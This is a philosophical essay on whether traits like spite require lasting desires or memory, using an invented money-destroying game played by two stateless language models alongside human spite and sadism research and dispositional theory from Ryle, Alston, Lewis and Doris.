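# Do Character Traits Require Motives That Last? Dispositions, Desires and Memory in People and Language Models

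## What does it mean to call a person or a language model spiteful?

Words such as "spiteful", "cruel" and "kind" name character traits, which are lasting characteristics that people use to describe, predict or explain what someone does. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what has to last. On one view, a spiteful person only has to be someone who would act in certain ways under certain conditions. On another, she must also have desires that continue from one occasion to the next, and for some traits she may need to remember her past. People now use the same words for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested such models for "envy-like preferences" and described their "competitive dispositions". Many models keep nothing from one conversation to the next, so a model can count as spiteful on the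 first view but not on the second.

In an invented case, a language model plays a money game in 200 separate sessions. In each one, the model and a stranger start with 100 points. The model can give up 5 points to destroy 50 of the stranger's, or do nothing. The stranger has no move, has done nothing to the model, and never comes back. Every session starts afresh, so in session 150 the model has no record of what it did in session 12 or to whom. The model destroys the stranger's points in 60 of the 200 sessions. A second model plays the same 200 sessions and does so in 4.

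The gap is too large to be luck. If the sessions are independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of destruction is about 24% to 37% for the first model and about 1% to 5% for the second. Something about the first model makes destruction more likely, which raises the question of whether it is spiteful.

Someone who calls the model spiteful might mean only that it would do the same again, destroying the points in about 30 of another 100 sessions. This attributes a disposition to the model, a property that consists in what its bearer would do or undergo under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition because a fragile glass would break if struck. The speaker might also mean that the model destroyed the points in those 60 sessions because doing so would hurt the stranger. This attributes a motive, a state that moves its bearer towards some outcome and explains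 why it acts. Or the speaker might mean that the model has something against strangers in general, which was there before session 1 and was still there between sessions 12 and 13, when nothing was running. The count of 60 in 200 directly supports the prediction about future sessions, but it supports the claims about motive only with further argument.

### Conduct, motive and pleasure in the definitions

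Some definitions of spite require no motive. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) collects definitions from several fields. Evolutionary biologists, following W. D. Hamilton, call behaviour spiteful when it has bad consequences for both the actor and the recipient. By that definition, the first model's 60 acts would be spiteful if losing 5 points is bad for a model. Legal theorists have defined spite as a litigant's willingness to reduce his own payoff "in order to" reduce his opponent's, so their definition does require a purpose.

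Marcus and colleagues themselves favour a narrow definition, on which spite must harm the actor as well as the victim. This harm to the actor, accepted in order to harm the other person, distinguishes spite from ordinary selfishness, aggression or sadism. Their Spitefulness Scale consists of 17 statements, which they tested on 946 students and 297 other adults. The statements mix conduct (dawdling at a shop counter) with purpose ("just to irritate him or her") and enjoyment ("Part of me enjoys seeing the people I do not like fail"). Gordon and Birney (2024), in *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample*, compared scores on the scale with behaviour in a task similar to the money game. Among 113 British participants, higher scorers were more likely to pay to destroy other people's resources, and among those who did, higher scorers spent more.

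A person who gives up money to hurt someone shows how much the hurt is worth to her, because she could have used the money for something else. Giving up 5 points may not show the same about a language model, because it is far from obvious that the model has any use for them.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who study risks from AI, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The agent need not lose anything by doing so. "Intrinsically" excludes an agent that punishes cheats merely to deter them. The definition covers a general wish to thwart others, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and hostility to a particular group. Because it concerns only motive, an agent could be spiteful without ever getting the chance to act, and the 60 acts are evidence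 of spite but do not constitute it.

In all these definitions except the biologists', spite is roughly a willingness to harm someone else, often to one's own detriment, for the sake of harming them and not for some further gain. Spite doesn't require pleasure, so a spiteful neighbour may get no joy from the feud.

Pleasure is central to sadism. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, measured sadism as a dispositional tendency to enjoy hurting others and reserved the word "cruelty" for the behaviour. In their first study, 71 students chose between killing live pill bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from being killed. Students with higher sadism scores tended to choose killing, and among high scorers, those who chose it reported more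 pleasure afterwards than those who chose another task.

The second study is closer to the money game. Students could blast an opponent with loud noise, although the opponent never chose to blast them. Some had to do a tedious letter-counting task before each blast, and those with higher sadism scores did more of this work. Buckels and colleagues infer an intrinsic motivation to make innocent people suffer. The inference is reasonable, since the students chose to do the work, but the evidence is thin. Only 39 students were in that condition, and the result was only marginally significant (p = .08) once the researchers controlled for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and gender.

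The word "sadist" is sometimes used broadly to include people who seek others' suffering without enjoying it. In the narrower sense, a sadist must enjoy it, so calling a model sadistic requires taking a view on whether it enjoys anything. Spite is an easier test case because it doesn't raise that question.

### Why the act does not reveal the motive

Economists have studied a game similar to the invented one for almost two decades. *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) introduced the joy-of-destruction game, in which two players each receive money and decide at the same moment how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying money earns them nothing. In one version, a random draw could also wipe out a player's money, so victims could not be sure whether the other player was responsible, and players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When victims could be sure, the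 rate was only 8.5%, according to a review of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026).

The title of the 2009 paper gives pleasure as the motive, but *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that pleasure is the usual motive. In that study, 300 students chose whether to destroy a partner's money in three settings: at the same time as the partner, in response to the partner's choice, and against a richer partner who could do nothing. Students were classed as spiteful if they destroyed every time, as reciprocal if they destroyed only when the partner did, and as averse to inequality if they also reduced the richer, passive partner to an equal sum. Only 1.7% were spiteful, while 45% were reciprocal, 6% were averse to inequality and 45.3% never destroyed anything. The share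 who wished to harm their partner may be even lower than 1.7%, because the design does not separate that wish from a wish to finish ahead.

The invented game rules out the most common of these motives, because the other player is a stranger who has no move, so the model has nothing to fear or retaliate for. In one-sided games like this, some people will harm a harmless stranger for no gain, though the share varies. Jeon and Mago list four experiments in which 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% of people chose to destroy.

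*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies and found that participants destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases, which is also the first model's rate. But *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) gave the same individuals repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost, and found that most were consistent, and that most either avoided harm altogether or did as much of it as they could. A group can therefore average 30% because some members nearly always destroy earnings and the rest nearly never do, whereas the model's rate comes from a single model that acts differently on different occasions in the same situation.

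A model might also destroy for reasons that have no close parallel in the laboratory. It may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training text is full of rivals who sabotage each other, or it may have taken the game for a contest. The wording of the prompt also matters. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models favour equal splits in games about dividing money, but that their choices can be shifted, for instance by masking the social context in the prompt. Some experiments also put a provocation into the prompt. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives its partner 50 points, learns that the partner gave nothing back, and may then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. A model that does so may be punishing meanness, which differs from spite towards a stranger.

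### Desires that wait, and episodes that end

Suppose the first model did destroy the points to hurt the stranger. How long did it have that motive?

Philosophers distinguish activated desires, which are influencing thought, feeling or action now, from standing desires, which last for a long period, including times when they have no such influence. For ten years, a man may want his former business partner to fail, yet think about it on perhaps fifty days. He still wants it while he is asleep or mending a bicycle.

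Activated desires can also recur without a lasting desire behind them. Psychologists draw a related distinction for schadenfreude, which is joy at someone's downfall. *Schadenfreude and the spread of political misfortune* distinguishes the episodic kind, a feeling about one event, from the trait. A person might readily feel this joy whenever a rival fails, without wishing for anyone's downfall in between. Similarly, the 60 acts of destruction could have come from 60 brief wishes to harm, each beginning and ending within its own session, or from a single lasting wish. "Persistent motivation" means the lasting kind, a motive that continues from one episode to the next and shapes action in each.

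"Episode" also has a technical meaning. In reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding some of its actions, an episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as a game of chess. The environment resets after each episode, but the learner keeps the adjustments the training algorithm has made using the rewards, so the player in game 500 is different from the player in game 1. For a language model in ordinary use, an episode is one conversation or task. Afterward the software clears the model's working text, and the model usually doesn't learn from the episode. The 200 sessions are episodes in this second sense.

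### What a stateless model keeps

A language model is a very large mathematical function. What it computes is determined by its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that developers set during training and normally leave fixed afterwards. The function takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The weights and the prompt fix the probabilities but not which tokens are drawn, so the same model can destroy in session 12 and abstain in session 13 when given the same rules.

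The context window is the text that the model can take in at once. During a session it holds the rules of the game, the moves so far and whatever the model has written, all of which are cleared when the session ends. A system prompt is text that a developer places at the front of the context window, typically to set the model's role, and the software inserts it again in each new session. With stored memory, a program outside the model saves notes from one session in a file or database and copies some of them into the context window of a later one. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the model processes these notes about its past much as it would any other text.

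A stateless model has no such store. Only its fixed weights and any standing instructions that someone supplies again carry over from one episode to the next. An engineer who inspected the first model after session 200 would find the same weights as before session 1. If its system prompt told it to finish ahead of the other player, it would have that goal in every session, but only because the developer had kept a copy of the prompt.

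### Four things that might persist

The basis of the disposition lasts between sessions. A basis is the underlying structure that makes a disposition hold, such as the molecular structure of the glass or, here, the weights. It persists as long as it stays the same, whether or not anything is running, but retraining can change it. Both models received the same prompts, so the difference between 60 and 4 must come from the models themselves, which for stateless models means the weights.

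A standing desire requires more than an unchanged structure. A glass has a lasting structure that makes it fragile, but it doesn't want anything. To have a standing desire, a person or model must continue to want something even while idle. It is debatable whether a file of fixed weights can meet that condition, and which part of the system would have the desire.

A motive aimed at one target lasts only as long as its bearer can identify that target again. *The effect of peer victimization on adolescents' revenge* gives "I will make him/her pay" as an example of the statements psychologists use to measure revenge, and such a statement has to refer to a particular person. In session 13, the first model cannot have a motive aimed at the stranger from session 12, because it has kept nothing that identifies that stranger. But a model can still identify nations, companies and famous people after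 a reset, because it read about them in training. Its weights could support hostility towards one of them that reappears whenever the name comes up.

Memory of an event persists when the event has left a record that the person or model can use later. The first model has no such record of its 200 sessions. The experimenter's log of them does not count as the model's memory, at least until someone pastes it into the context window.

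A person with a grudge usually has a brain that supports it, a wish to see the other person suffer, a specific enemy and a memory of the injury. Because these usually occur together, we seldom have to say which of them we mean by "still spiteful after all these years". A stateless model certainly has a counterpart to that brain, but it certainly has no memory of the injury.

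## Can a trait be nothing more than a tendency to act?

If a trait is only a disposition, the first model needs only its weights to be spiteful. The best-known defence of this kind of view comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many true statements about people's minds do not report anything going on inside them. To say that a lump of sugar is soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, even if nothing is happening in it now. In the same way, a man who is fast asleep can know French, because when awake he would usually cope with a French newspaper or a question in French.

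Ryle compared dispositional statements to scientific laws. A law lets us infer one fact from another, such as the presence of a bacterium from the presence of a disease, and Ryle called it an "inference-ticket". A dispositional statement allows similar inferences about a particular thing or person. Anyone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer that he understood the French telegram he just read. Ryle thought it a mistake to look for a hidden process behind such statements. People already predict and explain what Doe does without having found one, and those who believe in the process only infer it from the success of those predictions. This is a good argument against hidden events, but a weaker one against hidden structure. A chemist who understands the structure of sugar can predict which other liquids will dissolve it, which nobody could learn from the word "soluble".

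If a trait statement is what Ryle called an inference ticket, then "the first model is spiteful" entitles us to predict how the model will act in its next sessions, even while nothing is running. That entitlement can end. Ryle pointed out that "He was a cigarette-smoker for a year" is a proper dispositional statement, so a disposition need not be permanent.

### Motives as dispositions

Ryle's account of character includes motives, which he also treats as dispositions. One of his examples is a man who boasts from vanity on meeting a stranger. For Ryle, this means that the boast fits a general truth about the man, which is that whenever he sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Alston quotes Ryle's summary that a statement of motive expands into "a law-like sentence and not a report of an event".

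The pattern covers more than outward conduct. Ryle wrote that when a motive is a trait of someone's character, that person is inclined to do certain sorts of things, make certain plans, indulge in certain daydreams and, in some situations, feel certain feelings. His account also covers resentment that lasts for weeks. A man vexed by someone's criticism still eats, works and plays games, but he keeps relapsing into a mood in which he harps on the injustice and daydreams about retaliation. Nothing resentful has to be going on in him between relapses.

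Critics have objected that a person can act from a motive on a single occasion. A man may boast from vanity at one party without being vain, so his boast can have that motive even if no general truth about him explains it. Similarly, the second model destroyed the points in 4 of 200 sessions, and those could be 4 spiteful acts by a model that is not spiteful. Ryle could reply that a ticket may be valid only briefly, so that for one evening the man was inclined to show off, and for one session the model was inclined to harm. This reply preserves the analysis of the single act, but a ticket that expires with the session is useless for predicting the next one. A lasting trait and a motive for one act therefore need separate evidence, even if both are dispositions.

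Some philosophers still defend a dispositional view of traits. Owens (2014) holds that having a desire or a character trait is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist. The dispositional view therefore has a narrow form, on which a trait is a tendency to act, and a broad form, which adds tendencies to think and feel. The money game tests only the narrow form, because it records only whether the model destroyed the points.

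### One kind of manifestation or many

Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" when it pairs more than one trigger with more than one result. An electron's charge disposes it to undergo different forces at different distances from another charge. A fragile cup may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. Most metaphysicians accept that multi-track dispositions exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), although E. J. Lowe denied it.

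Spite is plausibly a disposition that can show itself in many ways. A spiteful colleague might delete a file, withhold a telephone number, vote against a proposal she privately likes or smile at news of a failure, but she could be very spiteful without doing any particular one of these. A count of 60 in 200 therefore measures only one expression of whatever disposition the first model has. If the model also gave strangers bad directions and wrote cruel references for them, that would support calling it spiteful far better than another 200 rounds of the same game would.

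Barbara Vetter argues that because a disposition can have many different triggers, its definition should leave them out. She defines a disposition only by its manifestation, so a fragile thing is roughly one that can easily break. This works better for fragility than for spite. Destroying a stranger's points for no gain has the same immediate result as destroying them to stop him from buying a weapon, and we can tell which act involves spite only from the circumstances.

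### Why a simple "if" is not enough

The most direct way to define a disposition is with a single conditional. On the simple conditional analysis, which Ryle and several other philosophers endorsed, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if it were in C. Because of the word "would", the analysis also applies to things that are never in C. Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried to introduce "soluble" by a rule about what happens when a thing is actually in water, but that rule didn't determine whether something that never gets wet is soluble.

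C. B. Martin's counterexample, published in 1994, involves a dead electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin attaches a device, called an electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. Because the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, the analysis counts it as live even while it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead just before contact. In both versions, the conductor's approach changes the disposition that contact should reveal.

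A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A fragile glass wrapped in packing won't break when it falls, but it is still fragile. An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish would break if struck, although it isn't fragile.

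All of these could happen to a model in the money game. Suppose the host's software detects the rules of the game in a prompt and loads a gentler set of weights before the model answers. That would be a reverse fink, because the test removes the tendency it was meant to detect. A filter that intercepts the order to destroy before it reaches the game would be a mask, and a prompt might sometimes work like one too. A bug that records "do nothing" as "destroy" would make a harmless model look hostile. An experimenter who sees only the final scores could not distinguish any of these cases from one in which the scores reflect the model's actual tendency.

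### Attempts at repair

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by accepting its verdicts. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without its packing*, which it would do. Lewis objected to treating finks this way, because two wires that are identical inside could then differ in whether they are live just because one has a device attached. He thought a thing's dispositions depend on what the thing itself is like.

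Lewis therefore included the basis of a disposition in its definition. A thing is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it were in C and kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. This definition solves the problem of finks. The live wire with the reverse device attached is still disposed to conduct, because it has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them. For the model, B would be the weights. In the case of the host's software, the test is what the model would do if its original weights stayed in place, and it would still destroy the points about 30% of the time.

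Masks are harder, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Lewis's answer was to specify the circumstances more precisely, as Choi and Gundersen do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck and an identical unpacked one is, the difference depends on the packing, and Lewis had refused to allow that kind of dependence for the wires. Others have added "under standard conditions" or "other things being equal" to the definition. Unless someone can say independently which conditions are standard, this may make the definition empty, because any case in which a fragile glass is struck and doesn't break could be called non-standard.

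For language models, we can settle much of this by specifying what has the disposition. The glass is disposed to break, but the parcel containing it is not. Likewise, a model behind a filter can be disposed to destroy points even if the service that customers use is not. This doesn't help when the mask is inside the thing that has the disposition. In *Character and Consistency* (2002), Doris imagines being so shy that his friendliness never shows. Both traits are his, and both respond to the same situations. Training could similarly give a model a reluctance to make destructive moves while leaving whatever produced the hostile ones in the same set of weights. Choi has argued that nothing can have a disposition together with an inner feature that always cancels it, but several philosophers have disputed this.

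Doris is interested in the evidence for calling someone friendly and does not try to settle the metaphysics. He thinks that anyone who calls a person friendly despite their repeated failures to act friendly has the burden of proof. That seems right for models too. A developer who says that a model is "really" kind but that something keeps blocking its kindness should be able to identify the block and show how the model behaves without it.

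### From "would" to "how often"

Neither model would always destroy the points, so even a perfected conditional with "would" in it fits them badly. The same is true of people. Alston observed in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory* (1975) that a sociable person takes opportunities for company often, compared with some norm, but doesn't take all of them. Alston called traits of this kind frequency dispositions, and they have two parts, a type of situation and a type of response. Cooperativeness is complying with reasonable requests, and persistence is continuing an activity despite difficulties.

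When we say that someone has such a trait, we also claim that something fairly stable in them is responsible for the regularity in their behavior, but we don't say what it is. This claim distinguishes a trait from a pattern that arises by chance. In a language model, the weights can be the stable thing, which doesn't imply that they contain a desire.

For Alston, the high rate is part of what the word means. It would be self-contradictory to call a man very cooperative and add that he rarely complies with reasonable requests, whereas a man can have a strong need for company and seldom seek it. The degree of the trait is a function of how often the response occurs in a representative set of situations, along with its average size. Leaving size aside for a moment, we can write this as a weighted average:

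degree of trait = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the rate at which the bearer gives the response in situation 1, w₁ is situation 1's share of the representative set, and the shares add up to 1. If the only situation is the original money game, the first model's degree is 60/200, or 0.30, and the second's is 4/200, or 0.02.

The size of the harm doesn't affect that comparison, because the game allows only one amount, 50 points. The first model destroys an average of 15 points per session and the second destroys 1. In a game that allowed any amount, the model that did harm less often could still do more harm on average. A model that destroyed 5 points in 60% of sessions would average 3 points per session, while one that destroyed 100 points in 10% of sessions would average 10. Alston does not say how to combine frequency and size, and it isn't obvious which of these two models is more spiteful.

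David Manley and Ryan Wasserman reached a similar view through metaphysics. They hold that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, each a fully detailed scenario. On this view, one thing can be more fragile than another. The view is also compatible with masks and finks, since a packed glass would still break in plenty of the scenarios in which something strikes it. But there are infinitely many scenarios and no generally accepted way to weigh them. An experimenter who lists a finite set of prompts avoids the infinity but still has to choose the weights.

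### How high a rate is enough?

Manley and Wasserman also discuss Fred, who is violent on a third of evenings. They think he is disposed to be violent in the evening. But Doris requires that someone with a trait show it with "markedly above chance probability". Grover (2011), in *The Story of My Life*, reads this as more than 50%. On that reading, neither Fred nor the first model, at 30%, qualifies.

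That reading is stricter than Doris's text. He gives no figure, says that the standard varies from trait to trait, and suggests that a person who only sporadically falters may still count as a coward. The first model's 30% is below chance if "chance" means the rate of a coin toss, but a player who tossed a coin before every session would harm half the strangers it met, and we would hardly call that player harmless. A better baseline is how often comparable players destroy. The second model does so 2% of the time, and people did so between 0% and 15.5% of the time in the four one-sided experiments described earlier, so 30% is high by either comparison.

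If spite were judged strictly by comparison with other players, and every model came to destroy points in 30% of sessions, none would count as especially spiteful, although strangers would lose just as much. Doris avoids this problem by allowing that, in principle, everyone in a population could have a trait. His standard requires some of the test situations to be "diagnostic", meaning unfavourable enough to the behaviour that the person explains it better than the circumstances do. Helping a friend carry a light bag is poor evidence of kindness because almost anyone would do it. Destroying a harmless stranger's points without being told to, and at a loss to oneself, is much better evidence of spite, provided that the loss matters to the player.

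### How the choice of situations changes the answer

All 200 sessions used the same situation, so they show what Doris calls stability (behaving alike when the same circumstances recur) but not consistency (behaving alike across different circumstances). Doris accepts that people's behaviour is often stable but doubts that it is very consistent. He cites a 1928 study of schoolchildren in which Hartshorne and May found that honest and dishonest behaviour varied even across quite similar situations. He concludes that many traits are "local", so someone may be repeatedly helpful in one situation and repeatedly unhelpful in another that looks much the same.

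Suppose that the experimenter now runs both models in two more situations, with the following invented results.

| Situation | First model destroys | Second model destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stranger, original game | 30% | 2% |
| Harmless stranger, points renamed "meal vouchers" | 3% | 2% |
| Stranger who has just destroyed 50 of the model's points | 40% | 90% |

If the representative set contains only the original game, the first model's degree is 30% and the second's is 2%. With the two harmless strangers weighted equally, the first drops to 16.5% and the second stays at 2%. With all three situations weighted equally, the first scores about 24% and the second about 31%, so their order reverses even though neither model has changed. The order reverses whenever the provoking stranger makes up more than about 22% of the set.

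The experimenter could weight situations by how often the model will encounter them in use, which makes sense if she wants to forecast damage. Or she could choose the situations that the word "spiteful" is about. Someone who counts vengefulness as a form of spite, as Macé and colleagues do, has reason to include the provoking stranger, while someone who thinks retaliation is different from spite will leave him out. The second approach seems better for deciding whether a trait word applies, but it reintroduces ideas about motive, since the reason for leaving out the stranger is that harm done to him may be retaliation.

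A defender of the dispositional view can state the restriction as one on circumstances, so that only strangers who have done nothing count. But Alston noted that it may be more useful to define situations by how the person perceives them, because failing to comply with a request you never heard doesn't show that you are uncooperative. A model that misread a harmless stranger's silence as an attack would raise the same issue. If situations depend on what the person or model thinks is happening, the trait may still be a disposition, but it no longer simply links outward circumstances to outward acts.

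The meal-voucher result leaves it unclear whether the first model has a broad spiteful trait that the new wording happens to block, or a narrow one limited to games about points. Grover objects to such narrow, or "local", traits partly because there is no obvious place to stop narrowing them. A man who is brave when sailing in rough weather with Fred but not with Peter might have a trait of being brave at sea with Fred. She also points out that we use trait words mainly to predict how people will act in new circumstances, and a trait tied to circumstances already seen doesn't help us do that.

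Others think Doris overstates the inconsistency. Webber argues that the data support local traits only if we crudely treat a trait as a link between stimulus and response and leave out inner events such as inclinations. According to a review of Christian Miller's *Character and Moral Psychology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Miller holds that most people have broad traits that produce consistent behaviour, but that these are mostly "mixed" traits rather than the traditional virtues and vices. For the first model, this means that 200 repetitions of one prompt justify a precise claim about that prompt but only a tentative one about spite. Running ten sessions in each of twenty different situations would give more evidence about the trait, though less about each situation.

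### Must a trait already have shown itself?

A glass can be fragile without ever cracking, but in *Dispositions* (1953), Stuart Hampshire argued that a person normally cannot be generous without ever having done or even considered anything generous. Grover gives a full account of his argument. Hampshire thought that "he is helpful" summarises how a man has acted and thought up to now, and implies that his character is staying the same. In this respect it resembles "his hair is yellow". We may infer from this summary that he will help tomorrow, but that prediction is not part of what the statement means.

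Hampshire contrasted character traits with the causal properties of objects. Calling someone kind implies that she has acted kindly, but calling something soluble doesn't imply that it has ever dissolved. Unlike solubility, a character trait has to show itself over a period of time. And the conditions under which objects react are specific and stable, while descriptions of character are "vague, summary, interpretive and indeterminate". Because a description of character is a summary, it can still be true despite exceptions, so a generous man can occasionally be mean.

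Maria Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, also holds that a person has a trait only if they have manifested it. But Richard Brandt, who analysed traits as wants of a certain kind, thought that someone who had led a sheltered life and never faced danger might still be courageous. Miller, who told 3:AM that he thinks of traits as dispositions to think and feel, among other things, similarly allows that someone could be heroic without ever getting the chance to show it. Alvarez replies that such people may well turn out to be brave when danger comes, but until then they are only *capable* of courage.

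Grover considers a related case in which Scrooge has a complete change of heart overnight but dies in the morning before he can do anything kind. She says he might have the disposition to some degree, because he is more disposed to kindness than before, but he cannot fully have the trait. If so, something about him has already changed, and the disagreement is only about when to start calling him kind. Hampshire counted thoughts and feelings as well as conduct, so he might say that a Scrooge who wakes up delighted and plans to send someone a turkey has already shown his kindness.

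"Capable" is also ambiguous. Ryle distinguished John Doe, who can swim because he has learned and not forgotten, from Richard Roe, who can swim only in the sense that he could learn. Suppose that two women have both led sheltered lives, and that in a fire one would go back for the children and the other would run. Both could learn to be brave, as Roe could learn to swim, but only the first would already act bravely, and calling both "capable" hides that difference. If Alvarez means that the first woman would already act bravely but hasn't had the occasion, then she and Brandt disagree only about whether to call the woman brave.

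A better reason to hesitate to call untested people brave is that danger can change them. A recruit's first battle may make him brave, or it may destroy courage that would have lasted through years of peace. The battle would then work like Martin's device, changing the disposition as it triggers it, and there may be no settled fact beforehand about whether the recruit is brave. This supports Hampshire and Alvarez in many human cases, but it doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed while it acts.

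### A model that nobody has run

Suppose an engineer copies the first model's weights onto a new machine and never runs the copy. Its weights are identical to those that produced the 60 acts, so given the same prompts it would destroy points at the same rate. Someone who thinks a trait requires past manifestation might say that the copy has already been tested, since it is the same model and the 60 acts belong to it as much as to the original. That is reasonable for software, but it doesn't settle whether something that has never acted on a tendency can have the trait.

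A harder case removes the shared history. Engineers can make a new model by averaging the weights of two trained ones, and at first the new model has never produced any text. Suppose that such a model would destroy the harmless stranger's points in 30% of sessions. On Monday it sits on a disk. On Tuesday it plays 200 sessions and destroys the points in 60 of them, and its weights don't change. If a trait requires past manifestation, the model was only capable of spite on Monday but may be spiteful on Wednesday. Fragility has no such requirement, since a glass can be fragile before it breaks. The model is also the same on both days, and a correct forecast of its conduct would have been the same too.

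Alvarez and Hampshire could answer that trait words describe a life as well as predict behaviour, and that on Monday this model has had no life to describe. That is a fair account of how we often talk about people. "She was a generous woman", said at a funeral, describes what she did, and it would be odd to say it of someone who had never given anything. But a summary of what someone did is less useful as an explanation. Grover quotes Owen Flanagan's view that traits are supposed to name inner phenomena that help to cause behaviour, and a summary of earlier acts cannot cause the next one. Whatever explains the model's behaviour in Tuesday's sessions was already present on Monday.

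So for predicting and explaining what a model does, it is better to treat past displays of a trait as evidence for the trait than as part of it. That evidence is very important. Before Tuesday, nobody was entitled to call the averaged model spiteful, because nobody had any idea what it would do. Alston's definition allows this, since a rate over a representative set of situations can describe what a bearer *would* do in them as well as what it has done.

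### Why a past is not a memory

Hampshire and Alvarez require that a trait has already shown itself. Even if they are right, a stateless model can easily meet this requirement. The first model has destroyed the points 60 times, and it doesn't have to know that it has. If a man gave away half his wages for thirty years and then lost his memory of it, it would still be true that he has been generous. The evidence could be in bank records or other people's recollections, and for the first model it is in the experimenter's log.

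A model can also have a record of acts it never performed. The experimenter could paste the first model's detailed log of 60 acts into the second model's context window and label it "your previous sessions". This might change what the second model did next, but the record could not satisfy Hampshire's requirement, because the second model would still not have destroyed points 60 times.

Hampshire's requirement doesn't call for a continuing motive either, because the trend he asks for in someone's conduct and thinking can be made up of separate episodes. Sixty brief wishes to harm would make the trend just as real as one lasting wish would. Ryle made a similar point about moods. Someone is in a cynical mood only if enough cynical episodes occur, but no single episode has to last as long as the mood.

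## What do accounts based on lasting desires add?

As Alston pointed out, a man counts as very sociable only if he often takes opportunities to be with people, but a lonely man with a strong need for company may rarely take them because he fears rejection. A person can likewise have a strong motive, interest or attitude and rarely act on it.

If "spiteful" works like "sociable", the count of 60 in 200 comes close to measuring the first model's spite, at least in that game. If it works like "need for company", the count is only evidence of spite, and the second model could have the stronger wish to harm even though it destroyed the points in just 4 sessions.

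### How a desire leads to an act

Alston called concepts such as need and desire "purposive-cognitive" because they belong to a theory in which people act to reach goals and use their beliefs to choose how. In his example, Sam starts his car because he wants to be at his office by 9 a.m. and believes that driving to a certain parking lot is the best way to get there on time. Sam's abilities also matter because they limit what he can choose to do.

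In this theory, a desire and a belief together produce a tendency to act rather than the act itself, because people usually want several things at once. Someone has a tendency to do something at a given moment if he would do it then, provided that he could and nothing interfered. A man who wants to go to a party, and knows where it is and how to get there, has a tendency to walk towards his garage. He also wants to finish a paper, and his materials are in the study, so he has a tendency to walk there too. He can't do both, and walking in a direction between the two would get him neither, so he does whichever he has the stronger tendency to do.

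Alston could then define a desire by its place in this process. A desire for a goal is a state that produces a tendency to do A when combined with a belief that doing A will help to reach the goal, and a tendency to feel elated when combined with a belief that the goal has been reached. The definition doesn't mention how often the person acts on the desire. Given suitable beliefs, a strong desire has to produce strong tendencies, but the person won't act on a strong tendency when a stronger one opposes it. The lonely man's wish for friends may give him a strong tendency to speak to his neighbour every morning, but he may never do so because his fear produces a stronger tendency to stay silent.

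Alston explained how concepts such as desire relate to evidence by comparing "magnetic" with "has a free electron in the outer shell". Someone who learns that a bar is magnetic can predict at once how it will behave near iron filings. They can't predict anything observable from the statement about the electron without also knowing a good deal of physics. "The model wants to hurt strangers" is like the statement about the electron, because we can use it to predict what the model will do only if we also assume things about what the model believes and what else it wants.

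This makes claims about motive hard to refute. Someone who insists that the second model is suppressing hostility can attribute each harmless session to more restraint. Alston accepted that purposive-cognitive concepts are difficult to discredit, because a critic has to show that the underlying theory fails to explain what people do. But a claim about a particular person or model can still be tested if there is independent evidence of restraint, such as how the model behaves when the supposed reason for holding back is gone.

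Trait words also probably don't all fall on one side of Alston's line. If the painfully shy man in *Character and Consistency* really is friendly, then "friendly" is closer to "need for company" than to "cooperative". "Spiteful" may be similar. "She is very spiteful but rarely does anything spiteful" sounds odd, but less so if we add that she is terrified of being caught.

### Desires that outlast the moment

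The desires that push someone towards the garage or the study are activated desires, and they tend to be brief. Alston noted that they fade when people get what they want, when they are frustrated for long enough, or when something more pressing comes up. Even a person who craves power over others is sometimes wholly absorbed in something else, such as her tax return, but a description of her personality is supposed to be true of her even then.

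Alston's solution was that such a description attributes a latent desire, his term for a standing desire. He defined it as a general liability to frequently acquire activated desires of a certain kind. A woman with a latent desire to dominate others may not want to dominate anyone at the moment, but she often comes to want it, and she has the liability all the time. Lasting beliefs work the same way. A man with a lasting belief that new acquaintances will reject him isn't expecting rejection while he is home alone, but he tends to expect it when he meets someone.

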